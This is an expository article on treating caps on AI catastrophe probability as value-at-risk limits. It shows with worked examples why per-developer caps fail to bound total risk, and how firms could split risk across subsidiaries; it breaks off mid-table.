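# Value-at-risk limits and the splitting of AI catastrophe risk across developers and years

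## What a cap on catastrophe probability measures

A cap on catastrophe probability lets an organisation continue a dangerous activity only while the estimated chance of a disaster stays at or below a set figure, such as 1% a year. Researchers have proposed such caps for developers of frontier AI models. Anyone who writes a cap like this must ask whether keeping each developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe under 1% also keeps the world's chance under 1%.

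Capping each developer's probability of causing a catastrophe does not generally keep the combined probability under the same cap. If the cap is 1% and three developers are each just under it, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe can reach almost 3%. Banks had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they measured their trading risk with a statistic called value-at-risk. Mathematicians pointed out that the value-at-risk of a whole bank can exceed the sum of the figures for its branches. A probability cap is equivalent to a value-at-risk limit, so what finance learned about value-at-risk limits also applies to probability caps.

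### Why AI researchers discuss probability caps

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early case for such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, for instance at helping someone make a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards. Evaluators can test a capability more easily than they can estimate a risk, but capability is a proxy, since the harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold applies to the harm itself, so it can put cyberattacks and pandemics on one scale. It also settles what is acceptable before a developer has a finished model it would like to release.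 Aviation already uses risk thresholds. The US regulator wants failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

The main objection, which Koessler and colleagues accept, is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and a developer that must keep its estimate below a limit has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues therefore advised developers to use risk thresholds mainly as a guide for setting capability thresholds, and to let them inform but not dictate decisions.

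Practice has since moved only part of the way toward quantitative risk limits. Capability thresholds are still the usual form, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases like "meaningful uplift" are too loose to enforce consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, went further in August 2026. It proposed that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it, as Gan describes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In a worked example with three frontier companies, the group judges that this regime would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

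Any such scheme could fail because of bad estimates, but a cap on each developer can fail even when every estimate is right. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The loss L is the harm that an activity causes over a fixed period, measured in a unit such as deaths or dollars. Nobody knows the loss in advance, so L can take different values with different probabilities. The tail probability α is the small chance, such as 1%, that a rule allows for a loss above its limit.

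Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest loss x such that the chance of losing more than x is at most α:

VaR_α(L) = min { x : P(L > x) ≤ α }

In words, VaR is the least that one loses in the worst α of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, call it strange that this should be the most frequently asked question in financial risk management. Most people would rather know what one loses on average in those cases. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) gives that average. It takes the VaR at every level u between 0 and α and averages the results:

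CVaR_α(L) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(L) du

This quantity is also called expected shortfall. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) reports that two groups introduced it independently under the two names. Many finance authors quote the confidence level, 1 − α, rather than α, so their "99% VaR" is VaR at α = 1%.

An invented example shows how to compute both. Suppose a developer's year can end in four ways:

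| Outcome | Loss (deaths) | Probability | Chance of a greater loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| Small incident | 10 | 3% | 2% |
| Serious incident | 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe | 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 0% |

The first entry in the last column that is no more than 1% gives VaR at α = 1%. That entry is the 0.6% in the third row, so VaR is 1,000 deaths.

CVaR here is the average loss over the worst 1% of probability. The catastrophe accounts for 0.6 percentage points of that 1%. The serious incident makes up the other 0.4, so only part of its 1.4% probability counts. The average is 0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 600,400 deaths.

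Splitting a row like this is necessary because the shortcuts give wrong answers. Averaging every outcome at or above VaR takes in the worst 2% and yields 300,700. Averaging only the outcomes above VaR yields 1,000,000. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn against the common belief that CVaR is the mean of the losses beyond VaR. The definitions agree for smooth distributions. For losses that come in jumps, as in any table of scenarios, Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that some versions lose the mathematical properties that make the measure useful, and that one version keeps them for every distribution. The averaging formula above gives that version.

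If the catastrophe kills a billion people instead of a million, CVaR rises to 600,000,400, but VaR stays at 1,000 because the chance of losing more than 1,000 has not changed. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* (Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori, 2001) makes the same point with two portfolios. In the worst 5% of cases, the first always loses exactly 100 euros, while the second loses at least 100 euros, with no upper limit. Both have a 5% VaR of 100 euros.

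### Why the cap and the VaR limit are one statement

A probability cap needs a catastrophe line: the level of harm, written c, above which an outcome counts as a catastrophe. The cap then requires that the chance of a loss above c be at most α. Sarykalin and colleagues give the equivalence that ties this to VaR:

P(L > c) ≤ α if and only if VaR_α(L) ≤ c

The proof follows from the definition of VaR as the smallest x for which the chance of a loss above x is at most α. If the chance of a loss above c is at most α, then c is one such x, so VaR is at most c. Conversely, if VaR is at most c, then every loss above c is also above VaR. The chance of a loss above VaR is at most α, so the chance of a loss above c is too.

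If the line in the example is 10,000 deaths, the chance of crossing it is 0.6% and VaR is 1,000 deaths, so the developer passes on either reading. If 0.6 percentage points of probability then move from the serious incident to the catastrophe, the chance of crossing the line rises to 1.2% and VaR jumps from 1,000 to 1,000,000, so the developer fails on either reading. VaR often jumps like this when losses are discrete. A regulator who watched only VaR would have had no warning as the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.6% to 1%.

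A rule that "the probability of catastrophe must not exceed 1%" is a value-at-risk (VaR) limit, even if its writer has never heard of VaR. Like other VaR limits, it doesn't measure how far beyond the threshold a catastrophe goes. This has a practical advantage, because assessors don't need to estimate how many people the worst case would kill, a figure they might get wrong by a factor of a thousand. Sarykalin and colleagues also consider this a strength of VaR where models of the extreme tail are poor.

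Regulators in other industries often set several pairs of likelihood and severity, with a lower permitted probability for 1,000 deaths than for ten. Each pair is a VaR limit at its own α. Adding pairs constrains more of the distribution, but each limit still has the defect that the VaR of combined risks can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs.

### The four axioms of a coherent measure

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Write ρ(L) for the score that a measure gives to a loss L. The axioms are then:

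- Monotonicity: if one loss is at least as large as another in every outcome, its score is at least as large.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying the loss in every outcome by the same positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to the loss in every outcome adds that amount to the score.
- Subadditivity: two losses together never score more than the sum of their separate scores, so ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M).

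CVaR satisfies all four properties, while VaR satisfies the first three but not subadditivity. In some cases VaR is superadditive, meaning it assigns the whole more risk than the sum of its parts. This can happen with just two bonds that never default together.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001) use the example of a bank made up of branches to explain why a supervisor should care about subadditivity. If each branch holds enough capital for its own risk, the supervisor would like to conclude that the bank as a whole does too. That follows if the risk measure is subadditive. If it isn't, the bank's risk may be much bigger than the sum of the branches' risks, and inspecting the branches one at a time will not reveal this. A supervisor who sets a cap for each AI developer has the same problem, with developers in place of branches and the world in place of the bank.

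Many practitioners believed for years that VaR was subadditive because, as Acerbi and colleagues point out, textbooks illustrated it with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, for which it is subadditive. Catastrophe risk has a very different distribution, with most of the probability at or near zero harm and a sliver at extreme harm. VaR can fail to be subadditive for distributions of this shape.

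Subadditivity guarantees less than the opening question requires, though. If three developers each keep a coherent risk measure below some limit, their combined measure can still approach three times that limit. The supervisor knows a ceiling on the total, but that ceiling rises with the number of developers.

### How separate risks combine

If three developers each have a 1% chance this year of causing a loss above the catastrophe line, the total chance of such a loss depends on how their catastrophes are related.

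Suppose three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Their catastrophes are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the chance of the others. In that case, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe that year is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97.03%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2.97%.

The catastrophes are mutually exclusive if no two can happen together. Gan's model of the race between developers gives a reason to assume this, because a catastrophe that starts with any developer destroys what all of them were competing for. If the first catastrophe ends the race, developers A and B cannot both cause one. The probabilities then add up to exactly 3%.

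A common-cause event is a single failure that sets off several catastrophes at once. Three developers might rely on the same flawed safety technique, or the same attacker might break into all of them. If one shared cause accounts for each developer's entire 1% chance of catastrophe, either all three catastrophes happen or none does, so the chance of at least one is 1%.

| Relation between the three catastrophes | Chance of at least one | Average number per year |
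|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.97% | 0.03 |
| Mutually exclusive | 3% | 0.03 |
| One common cause | 1% | 0.03 |

Real cases fall between these, with some causes shared and others not. A ceiling holds for all of them. For two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

because adding the two probabilities counts the outcomes in which both events occur twice. Leave out the last term and the right-hand side can only grow. Repeating the step for more events gives the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however they are related. With n developers capped at 1%, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is at most n%. Mutually exclusive events reach the bound, so nobody can improve on it without knowing something about the dependence.

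The union bound covers catastrophes that one developer causes alone. Smaller harms from several developers can also add up to a catastrophe. If the threshold is 10,000 deaths and three developers each cause 4,000 in the same year, none has crossed it, but 12,000 people have died. A rule about the world's total loss has to deal with that case separately.

The last column of the table shows that the average number of catastrophes is the same in all three rows. In the common-cause row, the shared cause makes a bad year less likely, but a bad year then has three catastrophes. A measure based only on whether a threshold is crossed reflects the lower probability but not the number of catastrophes.

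The VaR of the total loss can exceed the sum of the individual VaRs when developers fail separately. Tasche notes that the two are equal when every loss rises and falls with one underlying factor, and that the same holds for CVaR. For CVaR this is also the worst case, so someone who knows each developer's CVaR but not how the losses depend on each other can add the figures to get a safe upper limit. VaR has no such easy general limit, because finding the form of dependence that makes the total VaR largest is, in Tasche's words, "a non-trivial task".

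## Testing whether each developer's cap limits the total

A per-developer cap can fail with only two developers. Suppose the cap is 1% a year, and each developer has a 0.9% chance a year of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 100 units, and otherwise causes no loss. The catastrophe line can be anywhere between 0 and 100, say at 50.

### Two developers

Each developer complies, because 0.9% is less than 1%. In VaR terms, the chance of losing more than 0 is at most 1%, so each developer's VaR at α = 1% is 0. If the two catastrophes are independent, the year can end in three ways:

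| Combined loss | Probability | Chance of a greater loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.21% | 1.79% |
| 100 | 1.78% | 0.008% |
| 200 | 0.008% | 0% |

The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.991², or 1.79%. Because that is more than 1%, the combined VaR is 100, the next value above 0, even though each developer's VaR is 0. A regulator who applied the same 1% cap to the pair would have to stop them.

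The example also works with probabilities other than 0.9%. *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)* (Imamura and Kato, 2025) gives the condition for two independent yes-or-no losses. In terms of a cap, each developer's probability of a loss must be within the cap, while the probability of at least one loss is over it. If two developers have the same probability and the cap is 1%, any probability from about 0.5% up to 1% meets this condition. With ten developers, the range starts at about 0.1%.

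The combined VaR can also exceed the sum of the separate VaRs when losses aren't exactly 0 or 100. *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) uses the same 0.9% in an example with two assets. Each asset's ordinary daily gains and losses follow a standard bell curve, and with probability 0.9% a shock adds a loss of 10. Shocks take up almost all of the 1% of outcomes that VaR excludes, so one asset's VaR is only 3.1, compared with 2.3 without shocks. With two independent assets, the chance of at least one shock is above 1%, so the combined VaR is 9.8, more than the separate VaRs' total of 6.2.

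If each developer's chance of catastrophe rises to 1.5%, both fail the cap, and each has a VaR of 100, which makes 200 in total. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 2.98% and the chance of two is about 0.02%, so the combined VaR is 100. VaR is subadditive here, even though the world is in more danger than it was at 0.9%. Subadditivity only compares the combined risk with the sum of the separate risks, so it can hold when both are unacceptable. The regulator's concern is narrower, that developers who each pass the cap may exceed it when combined.

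### Ten developers, and n

With n developers, each at probability p, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if the catastrophes are independent,
- np if they are mutually exclusive (as long as np is at most 1),
- p if a single common cause accounts for all of them.

At p = 0.9% this gives:

| Developers | Independent | Mutually exclusive | One common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.79% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
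| 3 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 9.0% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 36.4% | 45.0% | 0.9% |
| 77 | 50.1% | 69.3% | 0.9% |
| 111 | 63.3% | 99.9% | 0.9% |

Every developer in the table complies with the 1% cap. The last two columns are also the limits on the chance of at least one catastrophe. That chance can't exceed the sum of the developers' individual chances (the union bound) or fall below the largest of them. For ten developers at 0.9% each, it therefore lies between 0.9% and 9.0%. Measuring each developer's risk separately, however accurately, can't narrow that range.

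A regulator may want to turn the question round and ask how many independent developers it takes to pass some tolerated level τ. The total passes τ when

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ > τ, which is the same as (1 − p)ⁿ < 1 − τ.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) < ln(1 − τ). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n > ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

For τ = 50% and p = 0.9%, the right-hand side is 0.6931 / 0.00904, or 76.7, so it takes 77 developers for the total risk to pass 50%. It takes 12 to pass 10% and six to pass 5%. For small τ, the formula is close to τ/p, so a regulator can estimate the number in their head.

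If the catastrophes are independent and no developer's probability drops below some fixed positive floor, the total approaches certainty as developers are added. This happens because the sum of the probabilities grows without limit. If each new developer were instead half as risky as the one before, starting from 0.9%, the sum would never reach 1.8%, and neither would the total. If a single common cause produced all the catastrophes, the total would stay at 0.9% for any number of developers.

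The most practical limit on the total is the number of developers. There aren't 77 frontier developers, and the worked example that Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project has three. Under a 1% cap, three developers can bring the total to at most 3%. That is three times the cap, which is already a problem for a rule that consists of one number. The multiple grows if the regulator applies the cap to something more numerous than developers, such as releases, or if the cap renews every year.

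### Shared causes and simultaneous catastrophes

As with three developers, a common cause makes years with a catastrophe rarer but increases the average number of catastrophes in those years. For ten developers, each with a 0.9% annual chance of a catastrophe, the overall average is 0.09 catastrophes a year in every row below.

| Relation between the ten catastrophes | At least one | Two or more | Combined VaR at α = 1% |
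|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 9.0% | 0% | 100 |
| Independent | 8.6% | 0.35% | 100 |
| Shared weakness, present one year in ten | 6.6% | 1.9% | 200 |
| Eight fail together | 1.125% | 1.125% | 800 |
| One common cause, all ten fail together | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0 |

The "shared weakness" row is probably the most realistic. It assumes that all ten developers rely on the same safety technique, which has a one-in-ten chance of being flawed in any year. Each developer's chance of a catastrophe is 8.1% if the technique is flawed and 0.1% if it isn't. That averages to 0.9%, so every developer still complies with its cap. Once it is known whether the technique is flawed, catastrophes at different developers are independent. Frey and McNeil (2002), in *VaR and Expected Shortfall in Portfolios of Dependent Credit Risks*, find that all the standard commercial models of loan defaults share this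 underlying structure, with the state of the economy in place of the safety technique. An assessor who assumed independence would get the chance of at least one catastrophe roughly right, at 8.6% instead of 6.6%, but would put the chance of two or more at less than a fifth of its true value.

The last two rows show how badly VaR misrepresents the combined risk here. In the first, a shared event has a 1.125% chance of happening and brings down eight of the ten developers, picked at random, so each developer's own chance of failure is still 0.9%. The combined VaR is 800. If the shared event is slightly less likely but brings down all ten, the worst case rises to 1,000 while VaR falls to 0, because the event's probability is now below 1%. Ten developers with identical individual risks can therefore have a combined VaR of anything from 0 to 800, depending only on how their failures coincide.

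Research on loan defaults has mapped this range more generally. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) describes every possible joint pattern of defaults for borrowers who are interchangeable, meaning that swapping any two makes no difference, and measures how much VaR and expected shortfall vary across these patterns. *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models* (Babbs and Johnson, 1999) shows that the bounds on the chance of many defaults remain extremely wide even when every default probability and every correlation between pairs of borrowers is fixed.

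Studying developers in pairs cannot determine the chance that three will all have a catastrophe. Suppose three developers each have a 0.9% chance of catastrophe, and every pair is independent. If all three are also jointly independent, the chance of a triple catastrophe is 0.009³, or about 0.00007%. But if a catastrophe at any two developers always comes with one at the third, the chance is 0.009², or 0.0081%, which is 111 times higher.

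### Losses for which value-at-risk does add up

For some families of losses, VaR is reliably subadditive at the levels regulators use. The best known of these families are the elliptical distributions, which include the normal bell curve and the Student-t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails.

Haugh's *Risk Measures* gives a short proof that, for jointly elliptical losses and any α up to 50%, the VaR of the sum can't exceed the sum of the VaRs. The individual losses and their sum all have distributions of the same shape, differing only in centre and spread. The VaR of each is therefore its mean plus its spread times a constant that depends only on α. The mean of the sum equals the sum of the means, and the spread of the sum is at most the sum of the spreads, just as one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two combined. The constant isn't negative for these values of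 α, so the same inequality holds for VaR.

For normal losses at α = 1%, VaR is the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations. If two independent losses each have mean 0 and standard deviation 10, each has a VaR of 23.3, and the two VaRs add up to about 46.5. But the combined loss has a standard deviation of 14.1, so its VaR is 32.9.

The losses have to be *jointly* elliptical for this to work. Smooth, symmetric losses are not enough if the dependence is lopsided, though Haugh warns that many people believe they are. *In Praise of Value at Risk*, a column in Actuarial Review, explains how to build a counterexample from almost any two losses. The method is to simulate 10,000 years, take the 100 worst years for each loss, and pair the worst year of one with the mildest of the other's 100, the second worst with the second mildest, and so on. If there are no ties, all 100 combined losses exceed the sum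 of the two separate VaRs, so the combined VaR does too. The column calls this a "circus trick", which is fair because the pairing works only at the α it was made for.

A loss's VaR, averaged over every α from 0 to 100%, equals the loss's mean, and means add exactly. So if the combined VaR is lower than the sum of the separate VaRs at some levels, it must be higher at others. Imamura and Kato prove that, for losses with finite means, VaR is subadditive at every level only if the losses move perfectly together, in which case it is exactly additive. Mohammed (2025), in *VaR at Its Extremes*, extends this to any losses that can't be negative, such as harm from AI, whether or not their means are finite.

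For normal losses the bad levels are all above 50%, where no regulator looks. For two independent developers at 0.9%, they are here:

| Tail probability α | Sum of the separate VaRs | Combined VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0081% | 200 | 200 |
| From 0.0081% to 0.9% | 200 | 100 |
| From 0.9% to 1.79% | 0 | 100 |
| 1.79% and above | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows cover ranges of equal width (0.89 percentage points), as the averaging argument requires. The bad range starts at the developers' own probability, and a 1% cap falls inside it.

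A stricter cap does not solve the problem if developers adjust to it. Hofert and McNeil (2015), in *Subadditivity of value-at-risk for Bernoulli random variables*, studied portfolios of bonds that either pay or default, under several kinds of dependence. For a given portfolio, VaR is subadditive once α is small enough, which in the table above means below 0.9%. But for any given α, there is a portfolio for which VaR is superadditive. In regulation, the regulator fixes α first and the developers choose their probabilities afterwards. If the cap drops to 0.1%, two developers at 0.09% each recreate the problem at a tenth of the scale. This can happen without any intent to exploit the rule, since a developer that wants to spend as little as possible on safety will end up just under the cap.

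Actuarial Review recommends reading VaR at several levels instead of one, which would reveal the 0.9%. That is good advice for a supervisor studying a developer, but a cap applies at only one level, so the developer only has to meet the limit there.

### Fat tails, and why the defence of value-at-risk stops short

Daníelsson and colleagues give the most serious defence of VaR, and it covers losses that are extreme far more often than a bell curve would predict. A distribution has a fat tail if the chance of a loss above x shrinks only like a power of x. The exponent is the tail index. At an index of 2, the chance shrinks like 1/x², so doubling x divides it by four. Their theorem applies to two losses whose tails jointly have this form, and it allows any dependence between them except one loss being a fixed multiple of the other. If the tail index is above 1, which makes the mean finite, VaR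 is subadditive once α is small enough.

The case of two independent, identically distributed losses with tail index a shows why the threshold is a = 1. When α is small, nearly every large total comes from one large loss, so the total is about twice as likely to exceed x as a single loss is. The combined VaR is then about 2^(1/a) times the VaR of one loss, while the sum of the separate VaRs is 2 times that amount. At a = 3, the combined VaR is about 1.26 times the VaR of one loss. At a = 1, the combined VaR equals the sum, and below 1 it exceeds the sum, so diversifying increases VaR.

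Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, an early draft of the same work, tested this on simulated Student-t losses. They drew 1,000 samples of a million observations and compared the combined VaR with the sum of the separate VaRs at α = 1%. With a tail index of 1, the combined VaR exceeded the sum in about half the samples. With an index of 2 or more, it never did. The tail index of most financial assets is between three and five, so they concluded that banks did not need to give up VaR over subadditivity.

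Smaller samples gave some violations even where the theorem rules them out. In the 2012 version, with independent losses and a tail index of 2, the violation rate was 5.9% for samples of 300 observations, 0.9% for samples of 1,000, and zero for samples of 10,000. Daníelsson and colleagues attributed this to estimation error. With 300 observations, the 1% VaR depends on the two or three worst, which vary widely between samples. Fitting a smooth power-law curve to the tail cut the violations in one set of 100,000 simulations from 926 to 4. They also checked 49,141 pairs of S&P 500 stocks, using about twenty years of daily returns, and found no violations at α = 1%. At 0.1%, they found 410 with the raw data and fewer than 100 with the fitted curve.

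This is good evidence about stocks, but it doesn't carry over to a developer whose year ends in either nothing or a catastrophe. The theorem doesn't apply to a loss of 0 or 100, because such a loss has no power-law tail. The theorem also requires α to be "small enough", which for a yes-or-no loss is true only when α is below the developer's own probability of catastrophe. A developer that complies keeps that probability at or below α, so it can't meet this condition. Fitting a curve isn't possible either, because it requires data on large losses, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes.

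Daníelsson and colleagues knew of the gap. In their 2005 draft, they name two exceptions, a currency with a pegged exchange rate that is occasionally devalued and a risky bond that pays steadily until it defaults, and say that violations for such assets are likely to be "a matter of serious concern". They also simulate such assets, giving each a 0.5% chance of a jump of about 10. In samples of a million, the combined VaR at α = 1% exceeded the sum of the individual VaRs 43.8% of the time. The chance of at least one jump is 0.9975%, almost exactly the 1% level being tested, which probably explains why the combined VaR exceeded the sum in some samples but not others. The 2012 version drops this simulation but keeps the 0.9% example, with a note that it is especially relevant to credit risk.

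The draft's explanation for the exceptions, that the tails are so fat that the mean is infinite, is less convincing. A bond that either pays or defaults has a finite mean, yet VaR fails for it because all the probability of loss is concentrated in a single outcome. Actuarial Review rightly lists skewed losses and very heavy tails as separate causes of failure. Infinite means cause a worse failure than skewed losses do. *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026) shows that for independent power-law losses with a tail index of 1 or less, the combined VaR exceeds the sum of the individual VaRs at every α. Harm from AI can't literally have an infinite mean, since the number of people it could kill is finite, and Mohammed shows that VaR can't be superadditive at every level for losses with an upper limit.

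Frey and McNeil (2002) grant that the failure of subadditivity may matter little for ordinary market risks, but they warn against complacency with an example of 50 independent bonds. Each bond costs 95 and pays back 100, with a 2% chance of paying nothing. At α = 5%, an investor who buys 100 units of one bond has a VaR of −500, which is a gain, because the 2% chance of default is below the 5% cutoff. An investor who buys two units of each bond has a VaR of +100. By this measure, putting everything into one bond is safer. A supervisor who added up the 50 separate VaRs in the diversified portfolio would get a gain of 500, when the portfolio's actual VaR is a loss of 100.

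### Racing and the number of rivals

All of these sums use a fixed 0.9% for each developer. If developers are racing each other, that figure may depend on how many of them there are.

Armstrong and colleagues modelled competition between developers in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each of n firms has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a firm down, so a firm that cuts it is more likely to win, and its rivals then have a reason to cut theirs. Gan's model supports the same conclusion, since removing the contest closes most of the gap between racing and coordinated developers in every case he reports.

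In the 2016 model only the winner's safety counts, so a regulator has to specify whether a cap applies to a firm's chance of causing a disaster if it wins or to its overall chance of causing one. Suppose ten evenly matched firms compete, so each has a 10% chance of winning. If the regulator caps each firm's chance of disaster if it wins at 1%, the total risk is at most 1%, however many firms take part. If the regulator instead caps each firm's overall chance at 1%, a firm can comply with a 10% chance of disaster if it wins, because it wins only one time in ten. The total risk can then reach 10%.

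Competition also favors teams that ignore safety. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), such a team wins, and a larger group is more likely to contain at least one. If each team had an independent 20% chance of ignoring safety, the chance that at least one did would be 36% with two teams and 89% with ten. So even if nine out of ten developers obey a cap, the winner may be the one that doesn't.

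In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced in pairs and often chose the unsafe option, even when their own risk from it was set as high as 90%. Racing isn't inevitable in theory, though. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each pause or run at any speed. When the firms are level, both pause as long as their capabilities are not too far above the safety threshold, and the threat of a later race helps keep them paused. The model has only two firms, so it doesn't show whether a pause would hold with three or ten.

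If n developers each obey a 1% cap, their combined risk can't exceed n%, but racing affects how close they get to that limit. Two developers who would each run a 0.3% risk without racing have a combined risk of 0.6%, still under 1%. Ten who race each other up to 0.9% each have a combined risk of 8.6%, which is fourteen times the risk from five times as many developers. An assessor who measured the first two developers' risk before the others arrived would have to measure it again.

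## How far deliberate splitting can hide risk

A firm can deliberately reproduce the two-developer failure by moving two risky projects into separate companies. Each company then passes a limit that the firm as a whole would fail. Artzner and colleagues used this possibility to argue for subadditivity. If a regulator requires less capital from two separately incorporated affiliates than from the firm that owns them both, the firm has a reason to split up, even though its business stays just as risky.

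Subadditivity also has a drawback, because it lets two companies that merge hold less capital than they held separately. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* shows that this reduction can be large enough for the merger to raise the risk of losses exceeding capital. A regulator can therefore be too lenient on mergers as well as on break-ups, but under VaR a company can eliminate its entire capital requirement by breaking up.

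### Cutting a loss into slices

Galichon (2021), in *The VaR at Risk*, shows how a firm could get its requirement down to zero. Suppose a holding company faces these losses over a year:

| Loss ($ million) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 400 | 1% |
| 200 | 1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 0 | 90% |

The chance of losing more than $400 million is 1%, so VaR at α = 1% is $400 million. If required capital equals VaR, the company must hold that much. It can avoid this in four steps:

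1. Cut the range of possible losses into slices, so that the chance of the loss landing in any one slice is at most α.
2. Set up one subsidiary for each slice.
3. Sign contracts under which a subsidiary pays the entire loss if it lands in that subsidiary's slice, and pays nothing otherwise.
4. Work out the capital for each subsidiary separately. Each has at most an α chance of paying anything, so each has a VaR of 0, and so does the sum.

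Galichon points out that a firm could approximate such contracts with ordinary options.

In the table, each of the first five rows can be a slice. The $10 million loss is harder because it has a 5% probability and a single amount can't be divided into ranges. For losses like this, Galichon has the parent pick a subsidiary at random to pay the whole loss. With at least 1/α subsidiaries, or 100 at α = 1%, this works for any loss, since each subsidiary has at most a 1% chance of being picked. Fewer are enough if most years bring no loss. For example, five subsidiaries that split the 5% probability equally each have a 1% chance of paying the $10 million.

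The company therefore needs ten subsidiaries to cut its required capital from $400 million to zero. It still loses $18 million in an average year and has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Galichon calls the construction far too stylised to model what happened in credit markets in 2007 and 2008.

### Tolerances add up

Galichon left open how much a firm could save if it could create only a limited number of subsidiaries. Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, supply the answer. They prove that for any losses L₁, …, Lₙ and any tail probabilities α₁, …, αₙ,

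VaR_{α₁+…+αₙ}(L₁ + … + Lₙ) ≤ VaR_{α₁}(L₁) + … + VaR_{αₙ}(Lₙ)

The inequality follows from the union bound. Each unit i exceeds its own VaR with probability at most αᵢ, so the chance that at least one unit does so is at most α₁ + … + αₙ. In every other outcome, all the units are within their VaRs, so the total is within the sum of the VaRs. The total therefore exceeds that sum with probability at most α₁ + … + αₙ, so its VaR at that probability is no larger than the sum.

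This is a kind of subadditivity, but the tail probability on the left is the sum of those on the right. If a regulator allows each of five units a 1% tail, their separate VaRs don't measure losses in the worst 5% of outcomes for the five together.

Embrechts and colleagues also show that a firm can reach this bound. It sorts the outcomes from worst to mildest and gives the worst α₁ of probability to unit 1, the next α₂ to unit 2, and so on, and the last unit takes everything that remains. For the holding company with five subsidiaries at 1% each, the split is:

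| Subsidiary | Pays when the total loss is ($ million) | VaR at α = 1% ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 or 10 | 10 |

The VaRs add up to $10 million, which is the VaR of the undivided company at α = 5%. No other division of the loss among five subsidiaries gives a lower total. The requirement is $200 million with two subsidiaries, $100 million with three and $50 million with four. It stays at $10 million with six to nine subsidiaries and falls to zero with ten.

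Most of the saving comes from the first few splits, so a modest fee on each subsidiary would not deter the company. Galichon suggests that a regulator could add a penalty that grows with the number of units, but leaves open how large it should be. If the penalty in this example were $20 million per subsidiary, the company would still choose five, for a total of $110 million instead of $420 million if it stayed undivided. Staying undivided would be cheapest only if the penalty exceeded $200 million per subsidiary. A smaller penalty would still keep the number of subsidiaries finite. *Risk sharing for capital requirements with multidimensional security markets* (2018) uses a similar condition to rule out endless splitting, requiring that costs grow without limit as the number of subsidiaries increases.

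The split is also fragile. If the $400 million loss turns out to have a probability of 1.1% instead of 1%, subsidiary 2's VaR jumps from 0 to $400 million and the total from $10 million to $410 million, slightly more than the undivided company would have needed. Embrechts and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses, no optimal split is robust to small errors in the estimated distribution if even one unit uses VaR. This gives some protection against a firm that is unsure of its own risks. It helps less when the regulator relies on the firm's estimates, because the capital will look sufficient until somebody corrects the error.

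The inequality also applies to probability caps, where both the catastrophe lines and the tolerances add up across developers. If n developers each have at most a 1% chance of causing more than c deaths, the chance that they jointly cause more than n × c deaths is at most n%. The caps don't guarantee that the chance of jointly causing more than c deaths is at most n%, because smaller harms from several developers can add up to more than c.

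### How much a firm can save by splitting

The saving in the example stopped at $400 million because required capital could not go below zero. Wang (2016), in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, removes that floor. He defines the regulatory arbitrage of a risk measure as the gap between the score of a whole risk and the lowest total score that any division of it can achieve. He then sorts measures into four classes:

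| Class | What splitting can save |
|---|---|
| Free of regulatory arbitrage | Nothing, for any risk |
| Limited | A finite amount, for every risk |
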